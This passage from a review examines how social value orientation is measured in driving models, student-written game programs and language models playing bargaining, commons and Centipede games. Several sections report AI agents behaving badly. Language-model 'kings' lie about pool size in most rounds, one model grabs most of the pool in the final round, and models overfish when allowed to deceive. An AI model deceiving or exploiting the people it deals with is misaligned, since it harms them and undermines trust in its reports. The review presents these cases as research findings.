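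More recent driving models estimate angles in other ways. *SocialTraj* (2025) compares the rewards a vehicle's past movements brought to itself and to nearby vehicles, and assumes the driver's preference stays the same for a short while. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) estimates angles for pedestrians and vehicles partly from their average speed so far and how their current speed compares with the human average. Speed is easy to measure, but a pedestrian may walk slowly for reasons unrelated to their orientation, such as a bad knee.

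### What a driving model can leave out

*Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) points out that drivers share some benefits. Both gain from avoiding a collision, for instance, so it isn't obvious where that benefit belongs in a model that divides all rewards into "own" and "other's".

Suppose, for example, that yielding costs Ben 2 seconds and saves Ann 3. If he yields, an observer concludes that he values her time at more than two thirds of his own, which is an angle above 33.7°. Now suppose that yielding also removes a risk of collision that is as bad, for each of them, as losing 1 second. His net cost is then 1 and her benefit is 4, so he would yield at any angle above 14.0°. An observer who leaves out the risk may overestimate Ben's concern for Ann, because he yielded partly to avoid a collision himself.

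*SocialDriveGen* (2025) raises two other objections. First, an SVO angle alone can't separate reckless drivers, who care little about themselves or anyone else, from selfish ones, who care a lot about themselves. Second, drivers can't see where others are trying to go, so they can take account of another driver's apparent safety and comfort but not their goal. A driver who blocks an exit may not realise that the car alongside needs it.

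### Do programs resemble the people who write them?

Some artificial agents follow rules that a person wrote, so they may reflect that person's orientation. Zuckerman, Cheng and Nau (2018), in *Modeling agent's preferences by its designer's social value orientation*, tested this with students in artificial intelligence and game theory classes. The students took the Ring Measure and then wrote programs to compete in a tournament. In each round, two programs received a new, randomly generated payoff table and each chose one of two actions. The students didn't know how many rounds there would be.

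A program that can only play such games can't fill in a questionnaire, so the researchers turned the Ring Measure's questions into games. One question offers a choice between 26 for oneself with 97 for the other person, and 38 for oneself with 92 for the other. The researchers reversed Pruitt's decomposition by adding up what each player would receive from both players' choices, so if both pick the first option, each gets 26 + 97 = 123. They then rescaled the payoffs, inserted the games into ordinary play, and calculated each program's angle from its choices.

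Among 28 programs, the correlation between the program's angle and its designer's was 0.40 in the first round. It rose to around 0.55 over the next few rounds, and then fell. The decline came from programs that changed their behaviour in response to earlier moves:

| Type of program | Number | Correlation with designer's orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Looks only at the current payoffs | 12 | about 0.6 |
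| Responds to earlier rounds | 16 | −0.4 to 0.4, depending on the round |

These samples are small, so a correlation of 0.40 among 28 programs is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.67. The students also had a reason to hide their preferences, since their grades depended partly on how many points their programs earned. A student who wrote a cooperative program may have been generous, or may have believed that cooperation would earn more points. Since prosocial people tend to expect more cooperation from others, this belief alone could produce some of the correlation.

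Knowing the designer's orientation still helped an opponent. The researchers built a program that maximised the joint payoff against programs by cooperative designers and played safe against all others. It did better than a program that always used one of these approaches. But it chose its approach using only the designer's test result, so its advantage shrank in longer games, where adaptive opponents learned to exploit it.

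In a larger set of 71 programs, about 45 had the same angle with every partner. The others mostly became more cooperative with more cooperative partners. Zuckerman and colleagues therefore describe each program by a "behavioural signature", a list of angles with one for each kind of partner. These lists predicted tournament scores better than a single angle did. But they describe only how a program reacts, and a program could cooperate more with cooperative partners out of reciprocity or because doing so is profitable.

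### The same cooperation from different motives

Repeated games show most clearly why an act doesn't reveal a motive. Suppose Ann and Ben play their prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and Ben cooperates until Ann defects once, then defects forever. Game theorists call this a grim strategy, and Madhushani and colleagues included partners like Ben in their tests.

Suppose Ann cares only about her own payoff, and let *d* be the weight she puts on each round relative to the one before it. If *d* is 0.6, a point in the next round is worth 0.6 of a point now, and a point in the round after that is worth 0.36.

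- If she always cooperates, she gets 3 every round, which is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total.
- If she defects, she gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, which is worth 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when *d* is 1/2 or more. At *d* = 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting is worth 7. A purely selfish Ann then cooperates in every round, as a prosocial Ann would.

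The same calculation works for other orientations. If Ann gives Ben's payoff a weight of *w* relative to her own, and *w* is below 1/2, she cooperates when *d* is at least (1 − 2*w*)/(2 − *w*).

| Weight on Ben's payoff | SVO angle | Weight on the future needed to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.6° | 0 |
| 0.4 | 21.8° | 0.125 |
| 0 | 0° | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | −26.6° | 0.8 |
| −1 | −45° | never cooperates |

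At *d* = 0.8, Ann has enough reason to cooperate even if she would give up 1 unit of her own payoff to reduce Ben's by more than 2. An observer who knows *d* and sees her cooperate for a hundred rounds can therefore rule out only angles below −26.6°. If the observer doesn't know *d*, a patient individualist and an impatient person with some concern for Ben can look the same.

Negotiation has the same problem. In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained six agents to bargain with people over books, hats and balls. Each side could earn up to 10 points. They rewarded three agents only for their own points and gave the other three a "fair" reward, based on Fehr and Schmidt's formula, that penalised any gap between the two sides' points. The agents also differed in the partner they had practised with. Each agent then negotiated with nearly 100 people.

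| Agent's reward | Practice partner | Human's points | Agent's points | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Imitates people | 5.72 | 5.99 | 5% |
| Fair | Fair | 5.87 | 6.04 | 6% |
| Fair | Selfish | 5.59 | 5.80 | 5% |
| Selfish | Imitates people | 4.70 | 5.58 | 20% |
| Selfish | Fair | 4.59 | 5.20 | 24% |
| Selfish | Selfish | 6.18 | 5.90 | 10% |

The agent that left people with the most points gave weight only to its own. It had trained against a selfish partner, so it had learned that demanding too much ends in no deal, which earns nothing. The difference between it and the fair agents was small relative to the uncertainty in the averages, so it wasn't clearly more generous in effect. But nobody could have identified it as selfish from the points alone. The other two selfish agents left people with much less, so an observer who judged by results would have assigned the three agents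 different orientations despite their shared motive.

### Telling motives apart

An observer can learn more by choosing the situation. The table shows what Ann does under each of four motives, with the same payoffs as before. "Both" means she values joint gain and equality equally.

| Situation | Competitive | Individualistic | Joint gain | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated game, grim partner, *d* = 0.6 | defects | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
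| One round, Ben has already cooperated | defects | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| One round, Ben has already defected | defects | defects | cooperates | defects |
| Decomposed game: 1 for her and 2 for Ben, or 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |

The rows together separate all four motives, though no single row does. If Ann and Ben play only once, she has no reason to cooperate for the sake of later rounds. If Ann is told what Ben has done, there is no need to guess what she expects him to do. In a decomposed game, Ben makes no move.

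Varying the payoffs can then show how much weight, *w*, she gives Ben's payoff. If helping him lowers her own payoff by 1, she should do it when he gains more than 1/*w*. If she helps when he gains 2 but not when he gains 1.5, *w* is between 0.5 and 0.67. In a repeated game, the researcher can change only Ben's payoffs while a program keeps playing his grim strategy. An individualist who knows this has no reason to change her behaviour, so a player who does change hers probably gives some weight to Ben's payoff.

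These methods need some care with artificial agents. A person told that a game has only one round can take this into account, but an agent that has learned from thousands of repeated games may play as if more rounds will follow. Its first move then reflects what worked in training. Zuckerman and colleagues found a related problem in the students' code, where some programs had a fixed opening move that differed from their later play.

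In other ways, artificial agents are easier to study than people. A researcher can test the same agent against a cooperator, a defector and a grim player, restarting it each time from the same point so that it has no memory of the earlier tests. With language models, researchers can also sort the written reasoning by orientation. Researchers who built the agent themselves can check the reward they gave it. This tells them what the agent was trained to pursue, but not how it will act, as the apple-eating altruists in HarvestPatch showed.

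## What do language models do when their behaviour is sorted by orientation?

Before each choice in a *SOCIALEVAL* story, Chen and colleagues give the language model the protagonist's goal, public and private details about the protagonist, information about the other characters, and the dialogue so far. The model usually sees two possible lines, picks the one most likely to achieve the goal, and explains why. Its choice determines the next episode. The story ends after five or six choices on average, and the model succeeds if the protagonist achieves the goal. To reduce the effect of option order, the researchers shuffle the options three times and take the majority choice.

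They ask the model what will work, not which line it prefers, even when the goal is to make someone suffer a loss.

The main experiment covered 19 models, the newest from January 2025. Twenty graduate students also took part, playing 14 stories each. The table shows how often the students and DeepSeek-R1, the most successful model overall, achieved the goal.

| Stories | Students, Chinese | DeepSeek-R1, Chinese | Students, English | DeepSeek-R1, English |
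|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 60% | 58% | 60% | 57% |
| Negotiation | 60% | 54% | 55% | 53% |
| Assistance | 70% | 54% | 55% | 53% |
| Altruism | 70% | 52% | 70% | 51% |
| All prosocial | 65% | 54% | 60% | 53% |
| Competition (proself) | 55% | 32% | 40% | 31% |
| Induction | 65% | 27% | 60% | 25% |
| Conflict | 38% | 30% | 40% | 29% |
| All antisocial | 51% | 28% | 50% | 26% |

All 19 models did best in prosocial stories, worse in competitive stories and worst in antisocial stories. In Chinese, their success rates ranged from 37% to 54% in prosocial stories, 21% to 32% in competitive stories and 13% to 30% in antisocial stories.

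Negotiators pursue their own interests without any particular concern for others, yet DeepSeek-R1 did as well in the negotiation stories as in the ones about helping people. Its success fell only when the protagonist had to work against someone, so selfish goals in themselves don't seem to be the problem.

The exact percentages warrant some caution. One pass through the ten induction stories can only give a multiple of 10%, yet DeepSeek-R1's reported score is 26.85%. Chen and colleagues must have averaged several passes or used a scoring step they don't describe.

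### Are the models more prosocial than people?

Chen and colleagues conclude that language models are more distinctly prosocial than humans, because the models' success drops further outside the prosocial stories. In Chinese, the students' success rate was 15% lower in competition than in prosocial stories, and DeepSeek-R1's was 41% lower. These are relative differences, so the same drop in percentage points looks larger for a player with a lower starting score. In percentage points, the drops were 10 for the students and 22 for DeepSeek-R1. In English, they were 20 and 22, so the students' drop was almost as large as the model's.

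The gap in the antisocial group comes mainly from the ten induction stories, which are about talking someone into a loss. The students beat DeepSeek-R1 by 38 points on these stories in Chinese, but by only 7 on the conflict stories. If each student played two stories of each type, the conflict figure is based on at most 40 attempts and has a margin of error of at least 15 points either way. The broad claim about antisocial behaviour therefore depends largely on the induction stories.

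Even where the gap is large, a lower score could mean that the stories were harder, that the models lacked the skill to play the part, or that they had the skill but tended not to use it.

Prosocial stories have 11.6 plot lines on average, of which 1.45 succeed. A player who picked one plot line uniformly at random would succeed 13% of the time in prosocial stories, 17% in competition stories and 15% in antisocial stories, so by this rough measure the hostile stories are no harder. Their winning lines may still be harder to recognise, and the students' results in conflict stories suggest that some are. But the students did about as well in induction stories as in prosocial ones, so difficulty alone can't explain the models' results in induction stories.

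Skill clearly matters. The four models with the highest overall scores were also the four best in competition and in antisocial stories. Among the Qwen-2.5 models, the antisocial score in Chinese rose from 15% at 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 20% at 72 billion. But a general lack of social skill would have hurt the models in prosocial stories too, so a lack of skill could explain the low antisocial scores only if the models were bad at scheming in particular.

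*Too Good to be Bad* (2025) asked models to play characters ranging from moral to villainous and found that the worse a character's morals were, the less faithfully models played it. They struggled most with deceitful and manipulative traits, which fits the poor results in induction. General conversational ability was a poor predictor of how well a model played villains, and models with heavy safety training did especially badly. This suggests that the cause is training that discourages such behaviour rather than a lack of social knowledge, though training could also leave a model with less practice at it.

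Some small models did worse in antisocial stories than the rough random rate. Mistral-7B, for instance, succeeded in only 10% of them in English. A player that didn't understand the story should do about as well as chance, so these models may have favoured the wrong lines. This evidence is weak, because the random rate assumes that a random player reaches every ending equally often, which isn't really true.

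Researchers could separate reluctance from lack of skill by showing a model the same story and asking it, as an observer, which line would work. A model that picked the line that would work as an observer but chose differently as the protagonist would probably be reluctant. If a model chose wrongly in both roles, it would more likely lack the skill.

### Friendly lines that lose

Chen and colleagues' best evidence for a prosocial tendency comes from the lines that models chose. They marked each line as positive, neutral or negative according to the feelings, thoughts and actions it expressed, then looked at stories with a single successful ending in which people had succeeded and models had failed. Where models and people chose differently, ten models leaned towards positive lines, even though those lines led to failure.

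The selection of stories accounts for some of this. If a story can be won only with a harsh line, any losing line with a different tone must be friendlier, so a model that made mistakes at random would also look too friendly. Chen and colleagues found a similar tendency when they counted choices in all the stories, which is better evidence because that count isn't limited to failures.

Five models also wrote the protagonist's next line freely, and annotators compared it with the options to check whether picking from a list reflects what a model would write on its own. In Chinese, 67% of the free lines resembled an option, and in those cases the models had picked the matching option 81% of the time. The friendly choices are therefore probably not just a product of the multiple-choice format.

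Choosing a friendly line doesn't show that a model has a prosocial orientation, because a swindler also has reason to be charming and a good friend may have to say something unwelcome. A model may also choose the polite line because it wrongly predicts that politeness will work.

Chen and colleagues also give a weaker argument that models prefer prosocial behaviour, based on a separate task in which models had to identify the line that showed a given social ability. Claude 3 Opus, a model from Anthropic, beat the average student on the cooperation questions in Chinese (84.5% versus 82.7%), but the students were ahead in English. Recognising teamwork or trust also requires only knowledge of cooperation, so a high score doesn't show a preference for it.

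The experiment therefore shows only that these models did badly when success required working against someone, and that they often chose friendly lines that didn't help. That is a narrower conclusion than the paper's, and it doesn't show how much weight, if any, the models gave to other people's interests.

### Newer models point in both directions

Newer models have since replaced every model in the *SOCIALEVAL* experiment, but *One Model, All Roles* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that many models still have a prosocial bias and that it hinders their strategic reasoning. The newer *Social Arena* benchmark can't show whether the pattern by orientation still holds, because Wang and colleagues organise it by abilities such as role-playing and reasoning about mental states.

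Even among older models, the bias was not universal. In *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people and five models how willing they were to do things such as donate, volunteer and recycle. Only GPT-3.5 scored higher on average than the people did. But the researchers had given the models personal profiles, including traits such as empathy, so the results don't show how the models would answer without profiles.

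Recent models differ widely in how often they cooperate in experimental games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares them with people, who cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Four of Anthropic's most advanced models cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated between 1.5% and 6.3% of the time. The company that made a model explained more of the variation than the model's size, generation or ability to reason.

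*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found a similar split. Human cooperation rates in prisoner's dilemma studies range from 20% to 50%, but every model either cooperated far more than that or didn't cooperate at all. In a public goods game, where players pay into a shared fund, people's contributions usually decline over time, but seven of the eleven models contributed more at the end than at the start, and only one contributed less.

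A new version of a model can behave differently from the previous one. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) had eight models play a six-turn Centipede game with their reasoning mode switched off. Whoever stops the game takes three quarters of the money. In a version that ends with an equal split if nobody stops, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 continued at every turn. GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, chose to stop from the third turn on.

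Models that stopped early weren't necessarily selfish. GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B stopped at most turns, but both failed most of a test of whether they understood the rules. Saponara and colleagues also found that the models' Slider Measure scores changed with the wording and the order of the options.

High cooperation is just as hard to interpret. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), groups of models played a game in which players must keep a shared Mars settlement alive. The groups survived 81% of games, a higher survival rate than recent human groups had. The study suggests that the models may be inherently prosocial, but also that its set-up made them communicate more consistently than people do, which helps groups survive.

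### What did the first slider scores measure?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) were the first to give language models the Slider Measure. In *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models*, they tested eight models, including GPT-4, ChatGPT and Claude. They asked each model to describe a person with altruistic, prosocial, individualistic or competitive values, then told it to pretend to be that person and answer the six slider items. In some runs, the model first stated a goal for itself. The results show how well a model can play each part, but they don't show the models' own choices because the experiment had no condition in which a model answered without a part.

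Each score is 60 minus the distance in degrees between the model's angle and a target angle. GPT-4 came closest to the targets overall. Most models scored well on the prosocial part and poorly on the competitive part, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to safety training.

A model could produce much of that pattern by ignoring its part. Suppose it always answers at 45°, whatever it has been told:

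| Part | Target | Score for always answering at 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 45° | 60 |
| Altruistic | 57.15° | 48 |
| Individualistic | 0° | 15 |
| Competitive | −12.04° | 3 |

The model's altruistic score looks good only because the altruistic target is close to the prosocial one. The better models evidently changed their answers, but a high score on one part doesn't show that a model has understood that part.

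*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological testing of language models, summarises these results as showing that advanced models are predominantly prosocial. This treats a finding about how the models acted as a finding about what they are like.

An example in the 2023 paper shows another difficulty. A model playing an altruist chose 85 coins for itself and 50 for the other person, but mixed up the two numbers when it explained the choice, saying it had given away 85 and kept only 50. Someone who read only the explanation would call the model altruistic, even though its choice doesn't support that.

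### Bosses and kings

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) sorted models' written reasoning by orientation and recorded how much they took in games. Four copies of the same model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round, an agent can take up to $30, in steps of $3. Whatever is left doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. An agent's payoff for the round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves.

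Taking another $3 therefore earns an agent $1 and costs it $0.75, a net gain of $0.25, while each of the other three agents loses $0.75. If later rounds don't matter, an agent should leave the $3 in the pool if it values a dollar for the others at more than one ninth of a dollar for itself.

The four games differ in who has power:

- In the equal game, all four agents choose at the same time.
- In the boss game, one agent chooses last, after seeing what the others took, but can still take no more than $30.
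- In the king game, the last agent can take everything that is left.
- In the announcement game, the king also tells the others how large the pool is before they choose, and may lie.

Borah tested eleven models, with five runs per game. The share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds was 34.5% lower with a boss than in the equal game, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie. Among the six models Borah studied most closely, the kings who could lie lied about the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds, usually understating it.

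Survival in the equal game is weak evidence of concern for others. The pool recovers fully as long as the group leaves at least $60, so each agent can take $15 a round without reducing what is available later. A selfish agent that plans ahead would do that for eleven rounds and then take $30 in the last, because no rounds follow it. The results for Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, match this exactly. Its groups earned $920 in every run and took more than the sustainable share in one round out of twelve.

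Borah also checked two other explanations for the collapses. Renaming the king and peasants "Agent D" and "Agent A" made almost no difference to the two models tested, so they weren't just acting out a story about greedy kings. The models didn't all misunderstand the game, either. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answered every question about sustainable amounts correctly, yet as king it took an average of $72.60 in the first round.

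### Did the reasoning match the taking?

Borah sampled 360 pieces of reasoning from six models, 10 per model for each role in each of the three unequal games. Two annotators read each piece on its own and labelled it prosocial if it aimed at joint outcomes or others' welfare, or individualistic if it aimed at the agent's own payoff; they had no competitive label.

The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. This shows that annotators can apply the labels consistently, but not that the labels capture what drove the agents' choices.

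The samples are also small. If 8 out of 10 pieces are prosocial, the true share could be anywhere from about 49% to 94%. Some of the published percentages, such as 87% and 88%, can't come from 10 pieces or from 20 separate labels, and the paper doesn't explain how Borah calculated them.

The next table covers the agents in power for the four models that have percentages in every game. The first number in each cell is the percentage of reasoning labelled prosocial, and the second is the percentage of rounds in which the agent took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount.

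| Model | Boss | King | King who announces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78%, 8% | 90%, 63% | 50%, 82% |
| o3 | 83%, 25% | 78%, 56% | 14%, 34% |
| GPT-5 | 80%, 100% | 25%, 70% | 0%, 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50%, 84% | 57%, 50% | 0%, 100% |

If the labels predicted behaviour well, a high first number would go with a low second number. The correlation across the twelve cells is about −0.43, which is in the right direction but not strong. The other two models, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, reasoned mostly individualistically and took too much in at least half of their rounds in power, so the labels do seem to be somewhat related to behaviour.

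In one striking mismatch, GPT-5, playing the boss, took more than an equal share in every round, although 80% of its reasoning counted as prosocial. It usually took the full $30 while the workers took about $9 each, which left just enough for the pool to recover. Its reasoning about sustainability may have been sincere, but the same plan would also suit a selfish boss.

In the announcement game, the labels rank two models in the wrong order. o3's king sounded much more selfish than GPT-4o's, but it took too much in far fewer rounds and took a smaller share of what the others had left, 21% on average compared with 48%.

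Borah reports that subordinate agents reason more prosocially than those in power. Percentages for both roles are available for GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5, and the subordinates were more prosocial in six of the nine comparisons. The agents in power were more prosocial in the other three, by 3 points for GPT-4o in the king game and by about 15 points for o3 in each of the boss and king games. The clearest change came when kings could lie. GPT-4o's subordinates stayed at 88%, while its king fell from 90% to 50%.

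GPT-4o's behaviour as king also shows why one label may not be enough. For eleven rounds of the king game, it took modest amounts and wrote about both keeping the pool stable and maximising long-term payoffs. In the last round, it wrote that there was "no need to consider sustainability or regeneration" and took about $75. That raised its own payoff by $6.25 and cost the other three players a combined $56.25. An agent that valued their combined payoff at more than a ninth of its own would have taken nothing. Its earlier restraint therefore looks more like patience than generosity, even though the annotators labelled most of its reasoning prosocial.

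GPT-4o's last round is the one comparable with human play. Borah adapted the games from a 2011 laboratory experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker, in which people played only once and so had no later rounds to protect. The human kings took $18.16 on average, and GPT-4o's king took about four times as much in its last round. Borah calls GPT-4o the closest to human behaviour, but its king's similar average of $17.40 comes from the first round, when it still had later rounds to protect.

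## Can a language model be given an orientation?

Telling a language model in a prompt that it is prosocial or competitive usually changes how it plays. Saponara and colleagues tested whether these changes match the differences between people with those orientations. They gave eight models the slider answers of real people and compared the models' play in two Centipede games with that of the same group of people.

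The human data came from *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026). About 160 people played each game online for money after taking the Slider Measure.

### Play without a profile

In both games, a pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn, for six turns. The player whose turn it is can either take 75% of the pot and leave the other player 25%, or pass. On turn 1, Ann can take 30 and leave Ben 10. On turn 6, Ben can take 180 and leave Ann 60. The games differ only in what happens if Ben passes on turn 6. In the zero-end game they both get nothing, and in the fair-end game they get 140 each.

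People played very differently depending on the ending. The share who took the pot when they had the chance rose by about 12 percentage points per turn in the zero-end game but stayed near 20% throughout the fair-end game.

The models mostly played the same way whatever the ending, and much more rigidly than people. Several took the pot almost every time at most turns. The exception was GPT-5.1, which always passed in the fair-end game but began taking the pot in the second half of the zero-end game.

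### Adding a person's slider answers

Next, the researchers put one person's profile in the prompt and told the model to act accordingly. The profile listed the six slider items, the option the person had chosen for each, the resulting angle, and the name of the category. The human sample contained 56 different sets of answers. Each model played with each of these profiles, and the researchers averaged the results, giving more weight to the more common profiles.

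The error is the average gap between a model's probability of taking the pot and the rate at which people took it. An error of 0.24 means the model was off by an average of 24 percentage points per turn.

| | Zero-end game | Fair-end game |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without profiles | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Average error with profiles | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Average reduction per model | 25% | 36% |
| Models closer to people than a coin flip | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

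The largest improvement was about 70%. Qwen3.5-27B came closest to human play in the zero-end game and GPT-5.4-Mini in the fair-end game, both with an error of about 0.1. But GPT-5.4-Mini had failed most attempts at a test of the rules, so a model can match a group's average play without understanding the game well.

The coin does well in the zero-end game because people's rate of taking passes through 50% as it rises. If the rate starts at about 20% and rises by 12 points a turn, a coin is off by about 18 points on average. In the fair-end game it is off by about 30 points, which makes it easy to beat, but three models still did worse.

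Part of the improvement may also come from averaging. A model that always takes or always passes will be far from a human rate of 20% or 50%. If 56 different prompts make it sometimes take and sometimes pass, its average will probably move closer to the human rate, even if it reacts to the wrong features of the prompts. Saponara and colleagues therefore checked whether the models' choices followed the profiles.

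### Did the choices follow the profiles?

They did. The next table uses the researchers' fitted curves, which pool all eight models, to compare two common human scores, 8° (individualistic) and 37° (prosocial). The second column gives the weight a player must put on the other's payoff, relative to their own, to make passing worthwhile if they expect the other player to take the pot next. The turn 6 value is for the fair-end game.

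| Turn | Weight needed to pass | Zero-end: 8° takes | Zero-end: 37° takes | Fair-end: 8° takes | Fair-end: 37° takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 28% | 14% | 26% | 12% |
| 2 | 0.43 | 55% | 36% | 52% | 24% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 74% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 64% | 58% | 54% | 39% |
| 5 | 0.69 | 85% | 76% | 75% | 44% |
| 6 | 0.50 | 90% | 93% | 54% | 33% |

With the prosocial profile, the models took the pot less often on every turn except turn 6 of the zero-end game. If Ben passes there, he loses 180 and Ann loses 60, so a prosocial Ben has even more reason to take the pot than a selfish one.

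The models also took more often when passing required more concern for the other player. With the 37° profile, the order of the rates of taking matches the order of the weights in both games. With the 8° profile, only turn 4 is out of place. The models took less often on the last turn of the fair-end game, so they were not simply taking more often as the pot grew.

However, the models seem to exaggerate the difference between individualists and prosocials. By a rough calculation from these curves, averaged over the two games, two players at 8° would finish on turn 2.2 and two at 37° on turn 3.2. In Saponara and colleagues' human experiment, pairs with no prosocial member finished on turn 2.9 on average and pairs with two on turn 3.4. The human individualists also fit the textbook description less closely than the models' individualists did. Many of them passed at least once in the fair-end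 game, perhaps because they were aiming for the equal split.

A stricter test would check whether a model predicts someone's moves better from that person's slider answers than from a stranger's, as it should if a profile carries real information. The study compared only group averages, which can match even if the model is wrong about most individuals.

### Do the models have an orientation of their own?

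Saponara and colleagues also gave the models the slider items without any profile. They varied whether the model chose for itself or predicted a participant's choice, and whether the nine options appeared in the usual or reverse order.

Models scored higher on average when they predicted someone else's choice, and GPT-5.4 moved from a self-interested score to a prosocial one when the options were in the usual order. Reversing the order of the options lowered scores on average, although GPT-5.4's rose. The models' scores had no detectable relation to how they played the Centipede games by default.

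The effect of option order is better evidence against a stable preference than the effect of asking for a prediction, because reversing the list leaves every payoff the same. Predicting another person's choice is a different task from making one's own, and a selfish person could correctly predict that most participants would be generous.

The lack of a link between the models' slider scores and their play is harder to interpret. With only eight models, whose average scores all fell between about 8° and 37°, the study could easily have missed a modest relation. The models' default play changed little when the researchers swapped the players' names or the letters labelling the two actions, so the models do seem to have stable habits in this game, even if the slider doesn't measure them.

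Saponara and colleagues conclude that a model can be useful for simulating people without having stable social preferences. It only needs to turn a described preference into matching choices. This separates two claims that different evidence could overturn:

- **The model can act out a described orientation.** This would be doubtful if irrelevant profiles, such as lists of favourite foods, reduced the error just as much, or if the link between profile and play disappeared in unfamiliar games.
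- **The model has no stable orientation of its own.** This would be doubtful if its slider score survived rewording and reordering and predicted its unprompted choices in several different games.

### Mars: five angles in one settlement

Other researchers have assigned orientations to study how groups behave. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash played all five members of a Mars settlement, each assigned a different angle: −15°, 0°, 15°, 30° or 60°. The settlement's health starts at 100 and falls by 25 each round. Each player has 10 coins a round to spend on restoring the settlement's health or earning points. If health reaches zero, everyone loses; otherwise, the player with the most points wins.

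The player at −15° spent about 3 coins a round on the settlement and finished with 10 points on average. The player at 60° spent about 7 and finished with 4. When they could gain points by damaging the settlement, the first did so 60% of the time and the second 20%.

The prompts clearly changed behaviour, yet most groups survived. The study's two possible explanations are a prosocial tendency that prompting can't fully override and the players' regular meetings. Without the meetings, the survival rate fell from 81% to 71%.

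The rules suggest a third explanation. Over nine rounds the settlement loses 225 points of health, so the players have to restore a little more than 125, which takes about 2.8 coins per player per round, not counting damage from random events. The most competitive player's 3 coins were therefore roughly an equal share of what survival required. Because nobody can win if the settlement fails, even a ruthless player has a reason to contribute that much.

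The study also found a sign that the model exaggerated the effect of cultural outlook. In an earlier experiment with people, four groups with different outlooks spent similar amounts on the settlement, between 47.5 and 52.5 on average. When the researchers gave the model descriptions of the same outlooks, its spending ranged from 13 to 34.

### A fishery with elected leaders

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) gave orientations only to leaders. In most runs, eight agents fished in a lake that held up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the remaining fish multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 3. The simulation ended after six months or when the lake was nearly empty. At average growth, each agent could take 6.25 tons a month from a full lake without reducing the next month's stock.

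The table shows groups with one permanent leader, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o with instructions to be honest. There were ten runs of each kind.

| Leader | Leader's monthly catch, tons | Months survived | Groups that lasted six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 3.0 | 5.2 | 80% |
| Prosocial | 4.9 | 5.8 | 90% |
| Individualistic | 9.1 | 3.2 | 40% |
| Competitive | 34.7 | 1.1 | 0% |

In other groups, four leaders with different orientations proposed policies each month, and the remaining agents voted. Across all the models tested, these groups caught 55.4% more fish in total than groups with no leader and survived 128.6% longer. Voters saw the proposals but not the leaders' orientations, and they mostly chose prosocial or altruistic leaders.

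These gains may not be due to elections alone, because the groups with elections had four agents with assigned orientations, often including an altruist who took very little, while the leaderless groups had none. With GPT-4o and honest instructions, groups with a permanent prosocial leader lasted longer than those with elections, 5.8 months against 4.5. The main benefit of voting may be that it keeps groups from being stuck with a competitive leader.

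A small change to the prompt could matter as much as the orientation. When Gemini 2.5 Flash played a permanent individualistic leader with instructions to be honest, it took 5.4 tons a month and 90% of groups lasted. With the same orientation but a prompt that allowed agents to hide their reasoning and manipulate information, it took 15.3 tons and 20% lasted. Permission to deceive may have led the model to play a more ruthless character, but the other agents had the same permission and may also have fished differently.

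### Traders who keep or break their word

Wang, Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory*, had three copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trade resources for ten rounds. Each copy received 15 units of its own resource per round. A single unit was worth 1 point, a pair of different resources was worth 4 points, and a set of all three was worth 9. The copies first negotiated, then decided separately how much to hand over, so any of them could break a promise.

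Proself agents broke promises more often, mostly by delivering less than they had agreed to. They ended with resources worth 300.3 points on average, compared with 343.0 for prosocial agents. Each agent would have ended with 195 points without any trade, and with 495 if all three had shared everything equally. The proself agents achieved about 35% of the possible gain from trade, and the prosocial agents about 49%.

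The 43-point difference may be partly chance, because individual results varied widely, with standard deviations of 108.8 and 84.1. If each condition had five runs of three agents, as in the study's other experiments, the difference would not be statistically significant.

If the gap is real, it doesn't show that the proself agents were bad at pursuing their own payoffs, because all three agents in a group had the same orientation, and breaking a promise can benefit the agent who breaks it while making the whole group poorer. Putting one proself agent with two prosocial ones would show whether breaking promises benefits the proself agent. The prompt also described betrayal as an option that tends to become more common near the end, so orientation wasn't the only influence on the agents' choices.

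### Instruction or preference?

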